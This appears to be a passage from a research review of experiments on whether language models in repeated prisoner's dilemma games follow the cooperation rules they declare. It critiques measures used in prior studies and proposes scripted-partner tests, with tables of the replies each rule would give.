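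The result therefore describes mainly GPT-5.2, and it seems to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the AI follows the rule it states. But the AI may not have broken its threats, because the partner's defection came before the message. If the AI wrote, for example, "if you defect again, I will defect too" and then cooperated, that move did not break the threat. The partner may also have apologised in the chat and persuaded the AI to start afresh. A better measure would be the AI's move after the partner's next defection, before any further conversation.

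The treatment with chat only before the game avoids this problem because nobody can renegotiate during play. But in that treatment the researchers compared threats only with the opening move, before any defection had happened, so they had no cases to report. The comparison with the whole game includes later punishments but mixes them with all the cooperative rounds.

### The partner moves that would settle it

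The data, which Anwar and Georgalos have made available, may already contain part of the answer. Cooperation broke down in 26.8% (about 135) of the 504 games with chat beforehand, and in most of those the human defected first. A researcher could select the ones in which the human later returned to cooperation and look at the AI's next move, since TFT prescribes cooperation there and GRIM prescribes defection.

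The useful test of the declarations is to compare how often the AI forgave in games where it had declared TFT and in games where it had declared GRIM. If it forgave equally often in both, its declaration would not help a partner predict its play, even if the overall shares of stated and estimated rules matched perfectly. The number of suitable games might be small.

A new experiment could replace the human with a scripted partner. If the partner plays C, D, C, C, D, each rule on the researchers' list produces a different sequence of replies from the AI. The table leaves out ALLD, which is identifiable from its defection in round 1.

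| Rule | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | D | C | C | D |
| GRIM | D | D | D | D |
| WSLS | D | D | D | C |
| T2 | D | D | C | D |

The partner returns to cooperation in round 3, so TFT cooperates again in round 4 and T2 in round 5. The partner's second defection, in round 5, produces mutual defection with a WSLS player, who then returns to cooperation, while a GRIM player keeps defecting. With an 80% chance of continuing after each round, only about a third of games would naturally last at least six rounds, but an experimenter can keep the 80% figure in the prompt and choose games that happen to be long enough.

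The scripted partner would send the same few chat messages in every game. The experimenter could also ask the AI privately for its rule in half the games. If the AI's statement didn't specify how long the punishment lasts, the experimenter would score the TFT and GRIM readings separately.

### Newer models and untested steps

These experiments cover models from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.2. The results are a poor guide to models released since, because behaviour has already changed between versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both behaved like GRIM in the simplest prompts, whereas GPT-5 always returned to cooperation after mutual defection. Pal and colleagues also note that GPT-4 defected in every round when its prompt mentioned even a small chance of the game ending, while GPT-4o kept cooperating. The prompts differed in other ways, so changes in the models may not explain all of these differences.

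*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (2026) compares model generations more directly. When researchers described a personality in the prompt, earlier models tended to cooperate more and became easier to exploit. Later models cooperated more selectively, especially against exploitative partners. In every model, agreeableness had the largest effect of the five personality traits. As in Suzuki and Arita's work, the researchers assigned the descriptions, so the study doesn't test what models say about themselves.

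The table sets out what each of the four main studies would need to become a full test.

| Study | Description of the rule | Partner's moves | Main addition needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | None | Scripted | A rule declared before play |
| Suzuki and Arita | Assigned by the researchers | Every two-round record | The model's own rule, stated exactly |
| Pal and colleagues | None | Every one- and two-round record | A declared rule and some longer histories |
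| Anwar and Georgalos | Stated to the partner in chat | Chosen by people | Scripted defections and returns to cooperation |

None of the four studies gives a model its own ambiguous declaration and checks which reading its moves support. None compares how well a model follows its own declared rule with how well it follows a randomly assigned one, and none repeats the same histories with the declaration removed from the prompt. The two-round records also don't show whether a model that declares "cooperate unless betrayed twice" would account for the first betrayal after ten peaceful rounds.

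A basic version of the missing experiment would take about 450 requests per model, for fifty private declarations followed by fifty plays of each of two four-round scripts (D, D, C and D, C, D). By comparison, Pal and colleagues made about 40,000 requests for their five models.
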